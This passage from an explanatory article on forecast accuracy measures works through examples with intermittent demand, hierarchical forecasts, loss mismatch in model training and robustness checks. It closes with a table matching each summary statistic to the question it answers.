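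The choice also matters when forecasts have to add up. A retailer needs forecasts for each shop and for the warehouse that supplies them, and would like the second to be the sum of the first. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) works through a case with two products whose demand is independent and follows the same skewed distribution, with a mean of 2:

| Measure | Best forecast for each product | Sum of the two | Best forecast for the total |
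|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| MAE | 1.678 | 3.356 | 3.672 |
| Mean absolute percentage error | 0.693 | 1.386 | 2.674 |

Only mean forecasts can be added across products to give the expected total. A retailer who picked the forecast with the lowest percentage error for each product and added them would expect to sell 1.386 units in total, about a third of the true average. M5 entrants submitted forecasts only for individual products in individual stores, and the forecasts for higher levels were sums of these, so squared errors were the natural choice there.

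All of this assumes that the benchmark uses the arithmetic mean of the errors. Using a geometric mean amounts to taking logarithms of the errors after scoring, and Bosse and colleagues show that this favours overconfident forecasts. In their simulation, the forecaster with the best average by this measure understated the true spread by 10%.

### A product that sells on four days in ten

The measures conflict most for products that rarely sell. Suppose daily demand for a spare part is 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. The median demand is 0 and the mean is 4. A forecast of 0 is right on six days in ten and misses by 10 on the other four, so its MAE is 0.4 × 10 = 4 and its RMSE is √(0.4 × 100) = 6.32. A forecast of 4 misses by 4 or 6, which gives a higher MAE of 4.8 but a lower RMSE of 4.90.

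For sMAPE, suppose the software scores a forecast of zero as perfect when demand is zero. A forecast of 0 then scores 0% on six days and the maximum of 200% on four, or 80% on average. A forecast of 4 gets the maximum on the six days without sales and 86% on the others, because it misses by 6 and the average of 4 and 10 is 7. The table adds a forecast of 10:

| Forecast | MAE | RMSE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
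| 0 | 4.0 | 6.32 | 80% |
| 4 | 4.8 | 4.90 | 154% |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.75 | 120% |

Zero is the best of the three forecasts under MAE and sMAPE, but it is useless for planning stock. Across 100 such parts with independent demand, the shop would sell about 400 units a day while forecasting none. Under sMAPE, the forecast of 4 is even worse than the forecast of 10, because 10 is sometimes exactly right. If the software leaves out days when demand and forecast are both zero, the sMAPE of the zero forecast rises from 80% to 200%, and 10 becomes the best of the three. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend squared errors for data like these.

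The best number of parts for the shop to stock depends on what surpluses and shortages cost, which squared error doesn't measure. If each unsold part costs $1 a day and each missed sale $3, the expected daily cost is $12 with no stock, $9.60 with 4 parts and $6 with 10. Stocking 10 is cheapest, although 10 is the worst of the three forecasts by both MAE and RMSE. When a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus, the shop should forecast the 75th percentile of demand. The matching measure is the quantile loss, which weights each unit of shortage three times as heavily as a unit of surplus.

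### Models trained on different measures

Developers make the same choice when they train a forecasting model. A model trained to minimise absolute errors (L1 loss) moves towards the median, and one trained to minimise squared errors (L2 loss) moves towards the mean. Hewamalage and colleagues have seen papers that compare methods by MAE when only the proposed method was trained with L1 loss and all its competitors were trained with L2.

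If two models learned the spare part's probabilities perfectly, the one trained with L1 loss would forecast 0 and the one trained with L2 loss would forecast 4. The L1 model would have a 17% lower MAE and a 29% higher RMSE. A paper that reported only MAE could present the L1 model as better, although both models learned the same probabilities.

It is less clear how much this matters in published comparisons. Fildes and Makridakis saw little evidence of an effect, and Hewamalage and colleagues also cite Koutsandreas and colleagues, who found that training on one measure and testing on another had an insignificant effect on accuracy. These findings are compatible with the example, because the effect depends on how skewed the possible values are. The mismatch has no effect if they are symmetric, since the mean and median are then the same. Forecasting the mean instead of the median raises the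 expected MAE by only 3% for the moderately skewed demand in the retailer's example, but by 20% for the spare part. Even 3% is more than the gap between many neighbouring methods on a leaderboard.

The simplest remedy is to train every model to minimize the error measure used in the test. This is impractical for pretrained models, but many of them predict a full probability distribution, so researchers can use its median for MAE and its mean for RMSE.

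### Published guidance

Hewamalage and colleagues found no error measure that works for every kind of data, so they offer a checklist by type of series. They recommend unscaled MAE or RMSE when all series have the same scale. They recommend squared errors and an arithmetic mean if large errors matter most, and a median or geometric mean if a few unusual series should not affect the result. They also insist on including the naive and seasonal naive forecasts, since an elaborate method may not beat them.

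They advise researchers to choose one main measure and to calculate several others as a sanity check. This advice is compatible with Kolassa's argument that each measure needs its own forecast. A method tuned for MAE will naturally look somewhat worse by RMSE, but if its RMSE is several times that of its competitors, it is probably failing on some series, and the researchers should find out which.

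A results table is easier to interpret if its caption states the error measure used on each series, how the errors are averaged across series, and which quantity each model forecasts. For example, a caption could read "Mean over 500 products of the MAE in dollars; all models forecast the median." Researchers can also publish a file of every method's error on every series, so that readers can calculate any other summary of those errors and run most of the checks below.

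### Checks on a published average

Two quick checks show whether a mean depends on a handful of series. The first is the share of the total error that comes from the largest one, two or five series. The second is the ranking with each series left out in turn. The next table applies the second check to two methods on eight products:

| Product | Error of A | Error of B | A minus B | Lower mean without this product |
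|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | −1 | B |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | −2 | B |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | −2 | B |
| 4 | 9 | 11 | −2 | B |
| 5 | 12 | 14 | −2 | B |
| 6 | 20 | 22 | −2 | B |
| 7 | 44 | 53 | −9 | B |
| 8 | 300 | 240 | +60 | A |
| Mean | 50 | 45 | +5 | |
| Median | 10.5 | 12.5 | −2 | |

Product 8 accounts for 75% of A's total error and 67% of B's. Products 7 and 8 together account for 86% and 81%. B has the lower mean on the full set and when any one of the first seven products is left out. Without product 8, the means are 14.3 for A and 17.1 for B, so B's lead depends on that product. A has the lower median no matter which product is left out.

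Leaving out one series at a time can miss a ranking that depends on two series together. If the shop had a second product just like product 8, B would still be ahead after removing either one and would fall behind only after removing both. A better check is to sort the series by A minus B, largest first, and remove them in that order until the ranking changes. The number removed is the smallest that can reverse the ranking. A lead that disappears after removing one series out of 1,000 is much weaker evidence than one that remains after removing 50.

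The third check is an interval for the average paired difference. For the eight products, the average difference is 5 in B's favour, and the usual 95% interval runs from 14 in A's favour to 24 in B's. The interval includes zero because B's lead depends on product 8. In a bootstrap, (7/8)⁸, or 34%, of the draws leave out that product, and A then has the lower mean.

Neither interval is reliable for very skewed errors. Hewamalage and colleagues mention the textbook rule that averages of about 30 or more values roughly follow a bell curve, but it assumes moderate skewness. If errors are lognormal with a log standard deviation of 2, reducing the skewness of their mean to 0.5, a mild asymmetry, would take nearly 700,000 series. The differences in error between two methods can be almost as skewed when one series dominates them, so the interval should appear alongside the first two checks.

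The relevant uncertainty also depends on the use. If the shop will only ever sell these eight products, it needs forecasts from more dates rather than an interval over series.

Researchers should also count the series and values that can distort a measure or leave it undefined. For sMAPE, these are the zeros and near-zeros in the hold-out period. For MASE, they are the series whose past values hardly vary, such as the Danish hydroelectric series. The results table should include the number of undefined scores and how the researchers handled them.

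The last safeguard is to set any exclusion rule before seeing the errors. Bosse and colleagues removed about 13% of the observed values, most of which the forecast organisers had marked as anomalies. They also removed less than 0.2% of each model's forecasts because these were wildly wrong and had an "excessive influence on average scores". They did this to illustrate the effect of the log scale, and warn that a regular evaluation should usually count such forecasts. A rule based on a series' history or a documented recording fault treats all methods alike, but excluding forecasts because their errors are large makes the worst methods look better than they are.

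### Which summary answers which question

| Question | Summary | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| What will the errors cost in total? | Mean error in money, or a simulated cost | Share of the total from the largest series |
| How accurate is the method on a typical series? | Median scaled error | A high percentile, since half of the series can be much worse |
| How much does the method improve on a baseline, whatever the size of the series? | Geometric mean of relative errors | Limits on extreme ratios, number of zero errors |
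| On how many series is A better than B? | Share of series A wins | Average size of its wins and losses |
| How often does the method fail badly? | Share of errors above a limit fixed in advance | The reason for the limit |
| How good are forecasts that have to add up to a total? | Squared error at each level, including the total | Average signed error, to show bias |
| How much stock is needed? | Quantile loss | Costs of a shortage and a surplus |

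Mean sMAPE answers none of these questions particularly well, so the main reason to report it is comparison with older results.

For the eight products, the better method depends on what the forecasts are for. If every unit of error costs the same, the shop would have saved money with B, because B's 60-unit advantage on product 8 outweighs its 20-unit disadvantage across the other seven. For a new product that resembles the first seven, the shop has better reason to use A, whose errors on those products are 9% to 29% lower.
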